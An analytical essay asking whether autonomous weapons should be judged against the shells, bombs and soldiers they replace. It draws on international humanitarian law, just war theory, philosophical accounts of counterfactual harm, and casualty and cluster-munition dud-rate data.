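# Should AI harms be judged against the weapons and practices they replace?

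## The claim that a new weapon is no worse than the old one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and many newer kinds have come into use in the war in Ukraine. Since 2012 governments, military lawyers and human rights groups have argued over whether such weapons can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, and whether states should ban them. Defenders often respond with the comparative argument, which holds that a new system is acceptable because it does no more harm than the shells, bombs or soldiers it would replace.

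The simplest version of the argument starts from the fact that artillery shells and bombs are lawful weapons even though they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. A machine that can tell the two apart some of the time does better, so it should be lawful too. Wood (2025) makes nearly this argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writing that if a commander may bomb a target, "it is hard to see why a bot would be out of line."

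Any argument of this kind measures the harm or risk of the new system against a baseline. The weapon, person or practice that supplies the baseline is the comparator. In the simplest version the comparator is a shell or a bomb, while other writers use an angry or frightened soldier. Many opponents of autonomous weapons reject such comparisons altogether. They hold that some weapons and some ways of killing fall under an absolute prohibition, which applies whatever the alternatives would have done.

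### Legal, better, or safe enough

People use the claim that a new weapon is "no worse than a shell" to argue that the weapon is legal, that it is morally preferable, or that its risk is acceptable. The comparison alone doesn't establish any of these.

Because a shell cannot recognise anything, its lawful use depends on the gunner, who chooses where it should land and answers for that choice. The comparison therefore carries over to a machine only if the person who releases it can direct it, and foresee what it will do, well enough to answer for the result in the same way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law, doubts that users can do this. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know,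 the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. If that is right, the user may have less control than the gunner, even when the machine can recognise far more than a shell.

The older weapon must also be lawful by present standards, and it may not be. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), military lawyers at the US Naval War College, defend autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop* but note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. Showing that a new weapon is no worse than those bombs would not show that it is lawful now.

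Showing that a new weapon is no worse than the old one does not make a moral case for adopting it, because equal harm gives nobody a reason to switch. A defender has to show that the new weapon would do less harm, which means predicting both how the engineering will turn out and how armies will behave. The defender also has to assume that the amount of harm settles the question. People who think it is an affront to human dignity for a machine to decide that someone should die reject that assumption, even if the machine would do less harm.

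Anyone who calls a new system's risk acceptable because older systems carry a similar risk assumes that the older risk was acceptable and that the new risk will replace it rather than add to it. If a drone halves civilian deaths per strike but is so cheap that commanders order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though a strike-by-strike comparison favours the drone.

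### From Arkin to Wood

The moral version of this claim came first. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had published it by January 2008, when Schneier (2008) quoted the conclusion of his report in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin's goal was a class of robots that would obey the laws of war and "outperform human soldiers" in ethical conduct.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gave six reasons to expect that robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. Engineers can give it better sensors than a soldier has, and can leave out the anger and fear that lead to crimes. It need not be subject to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already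 believe, which probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine more information than a soldier can, and do so faster. A robot that served alongside soldiers could also monitor their conduct and report violations.

Arkin took the human soldier as his baseline, drawing on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report him. These figures cover only human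 attitudes and self-reported misconduct, and Arkin had no comparable figures for robots. He conceded that it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed. The problems he listed as still open included perception good enough to separate combatants from noncombatants, an ability that the comparison with a shell depends on.

The legal version of this claim developed in a dispute with Human Rights Watch. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, date the public debate to November 2012. That month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that treated growing autonomy in weapons as a legitimate aim, provided that commanders and operators could still exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch also published *Losing Humanity* that month, calling for a treaty to ban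 fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them, on the ground that they could not comply with international humanitarian law.

In their reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt and Thurnher argue mainly that the law cannot hold an autonomous weapon to a stricter standard than one with a human operator. Human Rights Watch had objected that an enemy could fool the machine by concealing weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that weaker forces have posed as civilians for centuries, sometimes successfully, and nobody has concluded that the deceived army's weapons are unlawful. Human Rights Watch had also objected that a machine cannot read intentions. The two lawyers respond that pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, where they cannot read intentions either. They also cite the Vincennes, whose computers correctly showed the airliner climbing while the crew believed it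 was descending to attack.

The demand for parity seems right, since a flaw that every weapon shares can hardly make one of them illegal. But it only answers objections and does not show that any particular system is lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this. They hold that an autonomous weapon meant for use against people in cities is unlawful in itself unless its sensors and software are good enough to distinguish civilians from fighters, a standard no shell has to meet.

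They deal with risk more briefly. Autonomous systems will malfunction, they write, but so do weapon systems "ranging from catapults to computer attack systems". They don't address the scale of these failures. The one real risk they name is tampering, in which an enemy takes control of an autonomous system and directs it against friendly forces or civilians. They add that other advanced weapons share this weakness. But an enemy can't take control of a catapult from a distance, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the baseline is a catapult or a computer attack system.

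After the Human Rights Watch report, Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* restated the moral case with an explicit baseline: robots should adhere to international humanitarian law better than humans do, without loss of military performance. If they could, Arkin thought, there might even be a "moral imperative" to use them, like the one Human Rights Watch had asserted for precision-guided munitions in urban areas. He also wrote that a ban might have as much success as an attempt to ban artillery, which is a point about enforcement and leaves open whether a ban would be right. He believed there were good answers to counter-arguments such as proliferation and a lower threshold for going to war, but he still supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

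By 2018 the argument had become a government's negotiating position. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for expert talks in Geneva, American officials listed five ways in which autonomy could spare civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better estimates of what a strike will do
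- automated targeting
- less need for troops to shoot back at once in self-defence.

The paper mostly compares new weapons with unguided ones. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years, with hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper ends with a plea to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. Much of its evidence, though, is about precision rather than autonomy. The laser-guided bombs were more precise, but people still chose the bridge as the target. The paper's example of the CBU-105 is closer to autonomy, since this weapon releases submunitions that detect and engage armoured vehicles by themselves, whereas older weapons scattered theirs without guidance.

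Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, took up the legal claim again in December 2025 and traces it back to Schmitt. He writes that after the exchange with Human Rights Watch, critics were careful for a time to separate objections to a weapon from objections to some uses of it, but within a few years they were conflating the two again. In his version, which is bolder than earlier ones, IHL places its duties on people, so it does not require weapons to discriminate, and rifles, grenades and shells do not. An anti-tank system that sometimes mistakes a construction vehicle for a tank is therefore another tool with known limits, and a commander may use it where those limits do little damage. He argues that a commander must sometimes use the machine, for instance when the alternative is to bomb a command centre with civilians inside. He limits these claims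 to existing and near-future systems that function reliably, and grants that a system without limits of time or area could pose grave risks.

### The rules that the argument has to meet

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as a shape, a speed or a heat signature. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, so the definition already covers mines, which the ICRC calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and the close-in guns that defend warships against missiles. Anderson and Waxman exclude mines because, on their reading, a machine "selects" a target only if it chooses among possible targets, whereas pressure or movement merely sets off a mine. The choice of definition affects which older weapons a new one is compared with. On the ICRC's definition, one of the older weapons most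 similar to an autonomous anti-personnel weapon is the anti-personnel mine, which many states have banned.

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. Four of its provisions matter most.

| Article | Name of the rule | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinction | The parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives. |
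| 51(4) | Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Nobody may launch an attack (a) without aiming it at a specific military objective, (b) with a weapon or method that nobody can aim at one, or (c) with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires. |
| 51(5)(b) | Proportionality rule | Nobody may launch an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. |
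| 57 | Precautions duty | Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. |

These rules do not prohibit every attack that will foreseeably kill civilians. The proportionality rule weighs the civilian harm against the military advantage that the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and what another weapon would have done is not part of that test. Article 57 introduces a comparison between weapons by requiring attackers to choose means and methods that minimise harm.

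The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is still subject to customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law arises from the general practice of states and their acceptance of that practice as law. Schmitt and Thurnher treat as custom Article 48, all three parts of Article 51(4), and the proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii). They say that most of the other rules in the same section of the Protocol, which includes the other precautions, are custom too.

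A rule of IHL can forbid a weapon itself or a particular use of it, and Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing the two. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it breaks the law. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a particular military objective in a city, so launching them against cities was plainly unlawful. But the same missile could be used lawfully against troops in open desert, so it was not indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if, in its normal or expected use, it cannot be aimed at a military objective or its effects cannot be limited to one.

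The comparison with shells is persuasive largely because of this test. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus can pass if its makers intend it for a remote desert or the high seas and its users can keep it there. But the comparison does not help to defend systems whose machine learning lets their behaviour change after activation, or systems so opaque that the user cannot predict or explain what they will do. The ICRC argues that such systems may be indiscriminate by nature, because nobody controls their effects. Wood replies that the proper question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. Which of them is right about a given system depends on how it behaves in trials and in the field, not on whether artillery shells can identify their targets.

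States may also ban a weapon by treaty even if it has not failed the general test. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people directly, and that restricts the rest by type of target, duration, area and human supervision. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules at UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks were held under a convention whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a stronger text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

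## Choosing what to compare with

Defenders of autonomous weapons have compared them with different things. The 2018 American working paper mostly used unguided bombs, Arkin used soldiers who admitted to mistreating civilians, and Wood uses bombs and shells. The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store in a town, and its new autonomous drone would probably kill three civilians. This figure is invented, and a real one would need measured error rates.

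| Comparator | Expected civilian deaths | Difference the drone makes |
|---|---|---|
| The unguided artillery that the army used in its last war | 12 | 9 fewer |
| The guided bomb that the commander would otherwise drop today | 4 | 1 fewer |
| A competent infantry team | 2 | 1 more |
| The best weapon available, a small guided missile | 1 | 2 more |
| No attack | 0 | 3 more |

Comparing the drone with the old artillery shows that the army has improved, but it has little bearing on today's decision if nobody is proposing to fire the old guns. The worse the army's record, the more easily any new weapon passes this test. Comparing the drone with the guided bomb better shows what the drone will change, but it requires predicting what the commander would have done without the drone, and the army partly controls that. If the army stops buying small missiles, its fallback gets worse and the drone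 looks better, although the drone hasn't changed. Comparing the drone with the best available weapon removes that advantage, but somebody then has to decide whether a missile counts as available when it is in a depot 500 kilometres away or costs twenty times as much.

*The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) recommends comparing autonomous weapons with existing ones in realistic scenarios. The right comparison then depends on what the machine takes over. An autonomous munition resembles the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that finds its own way to a target beyond the pilot's sight, because a person still decides to launch it. An autonomous aircraft that patrols for insurgents replaces a crew's judgement over a whole mission, and Horowitz thinks the risk of losing control of it is much higher.

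Whether a machine does better than the soldier it replaces depends on which soldier it is compared with. Horowitz notes that soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge and fatigue, so a machine might do better than the average soldier and still do worse than a competent one. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, argues that even a soldier who always obeys the law sets too low a standard, because the law permits soldiers on both sides to kill, including those fighting for an unjust cause. Eggert accepts that the law has reasons to permit this, because soldiers act under duress, their governments may have deceived them about the war, and they can rarely tell which individuals have a moral right not to be harmed. A machine is under no duress, so the permission does not automatically extend to it. But a human being still sends the machine, and that person may be as frightened or deceived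 as any soldier. Eggert answers that a justification for lenient rules on human conduct need not justify killing by machine. That answer puts the burden of proof on those who defend such machines, but it doesn't show that they can't meet it.

Comparing the drone attack with no attack counts all the civilian deaths it caused. This comparison also requires estimating the harm the ammunition would have done if the army had left it alone.

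### Harm as a difference

Most of these comparisons rely on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023, *Plural harm*). The size of the harm is the gap between how well the person's life goes and how well it would otherwise have gone. The account fits many ordinary judgements. For example, someone who blows up a food convoy harms the villagers it was going to feed, even though they never had the food.

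The counterfactual account of harm has a problem when a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose a drone kills a family, and an artillery battery would have killed them a minute later if the drone had missed. Without the drone strike, the family would have lived only a minute longer, so on this account the strike hardly harmed them. The battery did not harm them either, because it never fired. The account therefore seems to imply that nobody seriously harmed the family, even though they were killed. The comparative argument has this structure whenever a defender says that shells would have killed the same people anyway.

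The standard cases come from the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Case One, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The death is overdetermined, so neither gunman makes a difference, given what the other does. In Case Two, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it takes effect. Y's act shortens the victim's life by a few minutes but spares the victim pain, so by the counterfactual test it does no harm.

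Parfit kept the counterfactual test and added two claims. The first is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The second is that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. Specifying the smallest group excludes people who had nothing to do with the harm. Otherwise the group could include Fred Astaire, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

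In Case Three, X has again poisoned the victim, and Y can save another person's life only by doing something that, as a side effect, will kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit concludes that Y ought to do it, and that X alone is the real murderer, since Y would not have acted if X had not poisoned the victim.

People who say a shell would have killed the family anyway are claiming to be in Y's position in Case Three. They may be right if an enemy shell was about to land. But if the shell belonged to their own army, a commander could have called off both the drone and the guns, and the family would have lived. The commander alone is then the smallest group that harmed the family. An army cannot excuse its use of one weapon by pointing to another it was about to use. It can say the drone was the less harmful way to attack, but it still has to justify attacking.

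Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In the draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and traces the wrong to what each person had reason to believe. If the two gunmen shoot by coincidence, each expects to kill and acts wrongly for that reason. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the death was not yet certain and each made it more likely. This account fits military cases well, since planners decide which weapons will be ready long before anyone fires. If an operator can truthfully say that the target would have died anyway, the planners' earlier decisions may be the reason.

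Other philosophers have tried to keep the idea of group harm, with mixed success. Carlson and colleagues attack Neil Feit's version, on which two harmful acts always add up to a harmful pair. In their counterexample, a man with a terrible headache takes two pills, which cure it but give him heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured him without the heartburn. Each pill leaves him worse off given the other, so the pair counts as harmful. But he is better off than if he had taken neither, so the pair also counts as beneficial overall, which is a contradiction. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that the groups make no difference for the worse in the cases that group harm was meant to explain. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, instead blames the use of a single criterion for every act, when only some alternatives are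 relevant to the question that a situation raises. That seems right for weapons, because a gunner choosing between two munitions faces a different question from a government deciding whether to fight.

These disputes weaken the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway more than they help it. If a theory makes it hard to find any harm when two gunmen shoot the same man, it is a poor basis for calling a drone strike harmless because artillery was ready to fire instead. The same caution applies when an AI developer excuses its model's harms by pointing to competitors' models.

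### Before the event, and what people are owed

A historical baseline compares people with how they were before the event. Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended such a view in 1990 and later rejected it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a newer variant, on which an event harms people only if it causes them to be worse off. This easily handles the case of the drone and the waiting battery, because the family was alive until the strike killed them, and the battery did nothing. Prevented benefits are harder to account for. If a bomb destroys a shipment of medicine, the patients are no worse off than they were the day before, but the bombing has surely harmed them.

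Judging a whole weapons programme against a historical baseline means comparing this year's deaths with last year's. If a weapon arrives just as the fighting dies down, it will appear to have caused a drop in deaths that was really due to the lull.

A moral baseline compares what happens to people with what others owe them. Eggert applies one to autonomous weapons by asking whether they could spare everyone who has a moral right not to be harmed. By that standard, an army can't defend harming a civilian who has such a right by saying that the alternative was a bigger bomb. But the two sides in a war usually disagree about what they owe each other's civilians, so measurements of harm against this baseline will be disputed too. Seana Shiffrin, whose view Rabenberg also describes, drops the comparison and treats harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Being maimed is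 then a harm whatever the alternative was, but this account does little to help an army choose between two weapons that both maim.

### Where just war theorists set the baseline

Philosophers need a baseline to judge whether a war does too much harm for the good it achieves. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, imagines a war to remove a dictator that will kill 10,000 civilians. If the dictator would have killed 100,000, the war saves 90,000 lives, and that net figure is what matters. But the figure depends on what would happen without the war, and the obvious baseline, whatever the nation would otherwise have done, gives strange results.

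Hurka compares war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted, rather than with whatever the nation would otherwise do. Suppose a nation has a trivial cause for a very destructive war, and would otherwise fight an even more destructive war with no just cause. The second war can't make the first one proportionate. Or suppose two nations are considering identical wars, and one would otherwise spend the money on the poor while the other would spend it on tax breaks for the rich. If each war were compared with what the nation would otherwise do, war would be harder to justify for the more generous nation, which seems wrong. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, also argues for a counterfactual baseline with a "moral qualifier".

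McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, agrees that the most likely alternative cannot be the baseline. On that baseline, if a state would otherwise commit genocide, any intervention that did less harm than the genocide would count as proportionate. But he also rejects Hurka's proposal. Suppose the worst thing a state could permissibly do instead of fighting is to collect debts from poor countries. McMahan finds it arbitrary that, on Hurka's baseline, the relief to those debtors would help to offset the killing of bystanders.

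McMahan's alternative separates two tests. Proportionality compares a defensive act with doing nothing about the threat, and counts only the relevant good and bad effects the act would cause, including the harms by others that it would prevent. Necessity compares the act with other ways of averting the same threat. Neither test covers other ways the state could have spent its money. If a war would save 10,000 people and the same resources could save 100,000 from a disease, he thinks the war may be wrong, but not because it is disproportionate.

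In the ammunition store example, McMahan's tests compare the drone with different rows of the table. If the small missile would destroy the store just as reliably, the drone fails the necessity test, because it kills two more civilians. Now suppose that the missile and the infantry team are not available, and that the store holds a few rounds unlikely to hurt anyone. The drone is then the least harmful way to destroy the store, but using it is still disproportionate, so the army would have to leave the store alone. The claim that a drone kills fewer people than a shell therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should attack. It bears only on necessity, and it helps justify the drone only if no better means exists.

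The baseline of doing nothing also changes when other defences improve. In Boston Review, during the 2014 war in Gaza, the philosopher Frances Kamm discussed Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. She assumed, for the sake of argument, that rockets rarely got through and were the main source of harm to Israelis. The attacks on Gaza would then protect only a few Israelis, and the expected deaths of civilians in Gaza would have to be proportionate to that smaller goal. On this reasoning, better defences make an attack harder to justify, even if the attacking weapon is just as precise.

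*Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm, 2004), which discusses killing civilians to spread terror, ties the baseline to particular people. Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility sometimes allows an act that would ordinarily be wrong, if the agent could otherwise have permissibly done something worse to the same person and the chosen act does that person the least harm. Suppose bombing a munitions plant would permissibly kill Joe and Jim as a side effect, and killing Joe alone would achieve the same good. Kamm thinks killing Joe is permissible, partly because he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, while Jim is much better off.

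She extends this to attackers who would have held back. If they could permissibly have bombed the plant but chose not to, they may still count the bombing as the alternative. This is more generous to attackers than the counterfactual account, since the victim would in fact have lived. It is stricter in other ways. If enemy fire would have stopped the bombers from reaching the plant, the bombing does not count, because the victim would then be worse off than there was "any possibility of his being". The bombing also does not count if only somebody else could have carried it out. If the same rule applied to the choice of weapons, a militia without aircraft could not defend its drones by comparing them with air raids.

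Kamm also considers the prisoners on trains to Nazi extermination camps. She believes that if they were certain to die soon, the Allies could permissibly have killed them as a means of saving others. The enemy was going to commit the expected wrong in that case. Hurka excludes only wrongs that the nation itself would commit, and he counts the future killings by the dictator in his example as part of the baseline. So a defender may sometimes point to what a murderous enemy was about to do. This reasoning doesn't extend to "Otherwise we would have flattened the district" if flattening it would have been wrong, because the defender's own side would have committed that wrong.

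### Replaced attacks and added attacks

All of this concerns a single attack or a single war, but a new weapon can also change how often an army attacks. If H is the average harm per attack and N is the number of attacks, total harm is H × N. A cheap drone that halves H but triples N raises the total to 1.5HN. If harm per attack falls by a fraction r, the total falls only if the number of attacks grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − r). That factor is 2 for a weapon that halves the harm per attack and 10 for one that cuts it by 90%.

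Suppose an army used to make 100 attacks a year with older weapons, killing two civilians in each, and now makes 300 with drones, killing one in each. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300 a year. In 100 of these attacks, drones replace older weapons and save 100 lives. The other 200 attacks would not have happened without drones, and they kill 200 civilians. These added attacks should be compared with what the army would have done instead, such as attempting an arrest or not attacking, because it would not have used the older weapons. Some of them may still be justified if they shorten the war or stop a massacre, but a lower death rate per attack does not show that they do either.

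An army may attack more often when its weapons become cheaper, its soldiers face less danger, or the public objects less. Horowitz reports a worry that drones make war too "easy" for political leaders, and adds that artillery and manned aircraft once raised similar fears. That history could be reassuring, since people got used to those weapons, or it could mean the fears were justified each time.

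The number of attacks also depends on how long a war lasts. Samuel Moyn, who teaches law and history at Yale, argues in *Humane* (2021) that efforts to make American wars less cruel have helped to make them endless. *Samuel Moyn on the US' Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden* (Laczo, 2021) quotes the book's preface, where Moyn describes how many people became "less committed to peace than to making America's global violence less cruel". The proposed explanation is that when a war shocks fewer people, leaders face less political pressure not to start or continue it. According to The New Republic, drone strikes replaced mass bombing and small special forces teams replaced ground invasions, while the United States remained at war around the world. Moyn finds an early form of the idea in Leo Tolstoy, who, according to Publishers Weekly, believed that gentler war would break out more often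 or drag on. A war that does half the harm each month but lasts three times as long does 50% more harm in total.

Just Security's *Many Problems with Forever War* accepts that a boundless war fought mostly out of Americans' sight deserves questioning, but denies that too much humanity is one of its problems. It is hard to establish that more humane warfare makes wars longer. Brutal wars can be long too. For example, the American campaign against the Thanh Hoa bridge lasted seven years and used mostly unguided bombs. Cause and effect may also run the other way, if leaders who have already decided on a long war choose weapons that voters will tolerate. The historian John Fabian Witt has objected that law was already legitimating war in ancient times. If so, recent humane rules explain less about recent long wars. Moyn replies in Lawfare that he never denied Witt's point, and was arguing that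 the modern cause of "humanity" barely affected the laws of war for a long time.

Even if cleaner weapons prolong wars, there is a moral objection to keeping dirtier ones so that the public loses patience sooner. Civilians would suffer worse attacks now for the sake of a political reaction that may never come. Moyn's argument doesn't require armies to keep dirtier weapons, since people can oppose a war and still want its bombs to hit the right building. It doesn't prove that precise weapons increase total deaths either, but it does mean that anyone who defends a weapon by its harm per strike should also estimate how many strikes there will be, and for how long.

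### Who bears the harm

A new weapon can reduce total harm while shifting it onto different people. Suppose a town has 1,000 people living by the harbour and 1,000 on the hillside. Shelling aimed at the docks gives each harbour resident a 1% chance of being killed, so the expected number of deaths is ten, all by the harbour. Drones then replace the guns and pursue fighters to their homes, many of which are on the hillside. The risk falls to 0.1% by the harbour and rises from zero to 0.4% on the hillside. Expected deaths drop from ten to five, but four of the five are now on the hillside.

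How the deaths are distributed matters even more in a case from Kamm. Country A is fighting a just war against country B and can bomb a munitions plant in B by any of three routes. One would kill some of A's own children near the border, another would kill children in B, and the third would kill children in neutral country C. Under a rule that only minimises deaths, A should take whichever route kills the fewest civilians. Kamm denies that the routes are morally equal, and thinks a principle allowing A to treat C's children like B's would permit something impermissible.

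New tactics can also shift danger from soldiers to civilians. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, McMahan (2010) discusses NATO's use of a less discriminating mode of attack against Serbian forces. Its victims included ethnic Albanian civilians, whom NATO had set out to protect. A drone that keeps its operators out of danger raises the same problem if it puts civilians at more risk than the soldiers it replaces did. To show this transfer, a comparison has to count soldiers' and civilians' deaths separately, because a combined total would hide it and a civilian count alone would leave out the soldiers' gain in safety.

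A defender can meet this worry with a stronger condition, which is that the new weapon must leave nobody worse off than they would be at the baseline. Joe and Jim's case satisfies this condition, but the drones over the hillside do not. Whether the condition is adequate depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a massacre that the army itself would otherwise commit, a slightly smaller massacre of the same people satisfies the condition.

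The condition is also very hard to meet if it applies to outcomes, because two weapons rarely miss in the same way, so almost any change of weapon will kill somebody who would have survived the old one. A more workable version applies to risks and requires that nobody's chance of being killed goes up. Drones that cut the harbour residents' risk from 1% to 0.5% and left the hillside alone would meet this version, even if they killed someone who would have survived the shelling. A strike that kills people in a village nobody would otherwise have attacked fails both versions, even if it kills very few.

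## Measuring the harm done by the old and the new

The casualty figures for the ammunition store and the town by the harbour were invented. Real figures exist for some weapons, but armies, manufacturers, charities and journalists gathered them in different ways, and the figures rarely measure the same thing.

### How far shells miss

Gunners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots fall. For an unguided 155-millimetre shell, the standard heavy round in Western armies, the CEP at long range is typically 100 to 300 metres. For a satellite-guided shell such as the American Excalibur, it is about 10 metres or less, unless someone jams the signal.

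The other half of the shells can land much further away. If misses follow a bell curve and scatter equally in every direction, the share of shells landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). With a CEP of 200 metres, about 4% of shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and about 6% land more than 400 metres away. With a CEP of 10 metres, practically all of them land within 50 metres.

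These figures come mostly from firing ranges, where the crew knows its position and the weather, and nobody is shooting back. Using them to estimate harm also means assuming that the aim point is right. If a family has moved into a building that fighters left yesterday, a guided shell is more likely than an unguided one to hit the family.

Casualty counts come closer to measuring harm. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, compiles its counts from English-language news reports. For 2011 to 2020, it found that civilians made up 91% of the people killed or injured by explosive weapons in populated areas, but only 25% elsewhere. Its later annual counts for populated areas have stayed near 90%. The totals include car bombs and deliberate attacks on civilians as well as shelling, so a defender who used the 91% as a baseline would be comparing the drone with a mixture of lawful attacks and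 crimes. Armies also often hide their own losses, which pushes the civilian share up. The counts also don't give the number of civilians harmed per shell, which a comparison with a drone would need.

### Mines and the problem of counting later

The Landmine Monitor, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), about 84% were civilians, and half of those were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. The records presumably did not show whether the other 44 survived.

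Human Rights Watch (2025) reported 6,279 casualties in 2024, 90% of them civilians. Applying each year's civilian share to its full total gives about 5,650 civilian casualties in 2024 and 5,820 in 2025. Civilian casualties therefore rose by only about 3%, while total casualties rose by 10%. Most of the increase was among soldiers and other fighters, or came from changes in how people recorded the victims' status.

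The totals also depend heavily on who can report. In a preliminary count for 2025, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar. The final report listed 1,891, more than in any other country. All the explosions had happened before the first count, but the researchers had not finished collecting the data.

Even a complete casualty count would not give the harm done per mine. It would combine casualties from mines with those from unexploded shells and bomblets, and nobody knows how many of each are in the ground. Casualties also depend on how many people enter contaminated land. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the high total for 2025 partly to new use and production of mines. But in Syria, where casualties rose by more than 50% to 1,602, a Monitor co-author attributes the rise to civilians returning to land that was already contaminated.

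A comparison of mines and drones that counts casualties only on the day of an attack leaves out the farmer who steps on a mine ten years later. A drone that explodes on its target may do much less of this delayed harm, which is a point in its favour. But the comparison should also include drones that crash without exploding.

### How a one per cent dud rate became ten

A cluster shell opens in the air and scatters small bombs called bomblets. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill anyone who later disturbs them. Older American bomblets had high dud rates, so Israel Military Industries designed the M85 with a self-destruct mechanism. Users and manufacturers commonly claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s would fail. Israel fired them into southern Lebanon in 2006, which gave investigators an unusual chance to check that claim.

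*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared test results with what clearance teams found on the ground. It was a collaboration between a former British bomb disposal officer, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid.

| Dud rate | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | British acceptance tests | The rate that British commanders assumed when they used M85s in Iraq in 2003 |
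| 2.3% | A British trial in Norway in 2005 | Bomblets fired on a test range |
| 1.11% | Norwegian tests in 2006 | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, fired onto flat, hard gravel |
| 4–8% | A bomb disposal expert who served in Iraq | A recollection of two to four duds per shell |
| 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | Clearance at three sites in Lebanon | 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets, counting only shells that opened normally |
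| 25% | Clearance at one of the same three sites | 49 duds among 196 bomblets, including shells that opened too low or not at all |

At the Norwegian rate, 392 bomblets would have left about four duds, but the teams found 42. They worked out the number of bomblets from the remains of the shells, each of which had carried 49.

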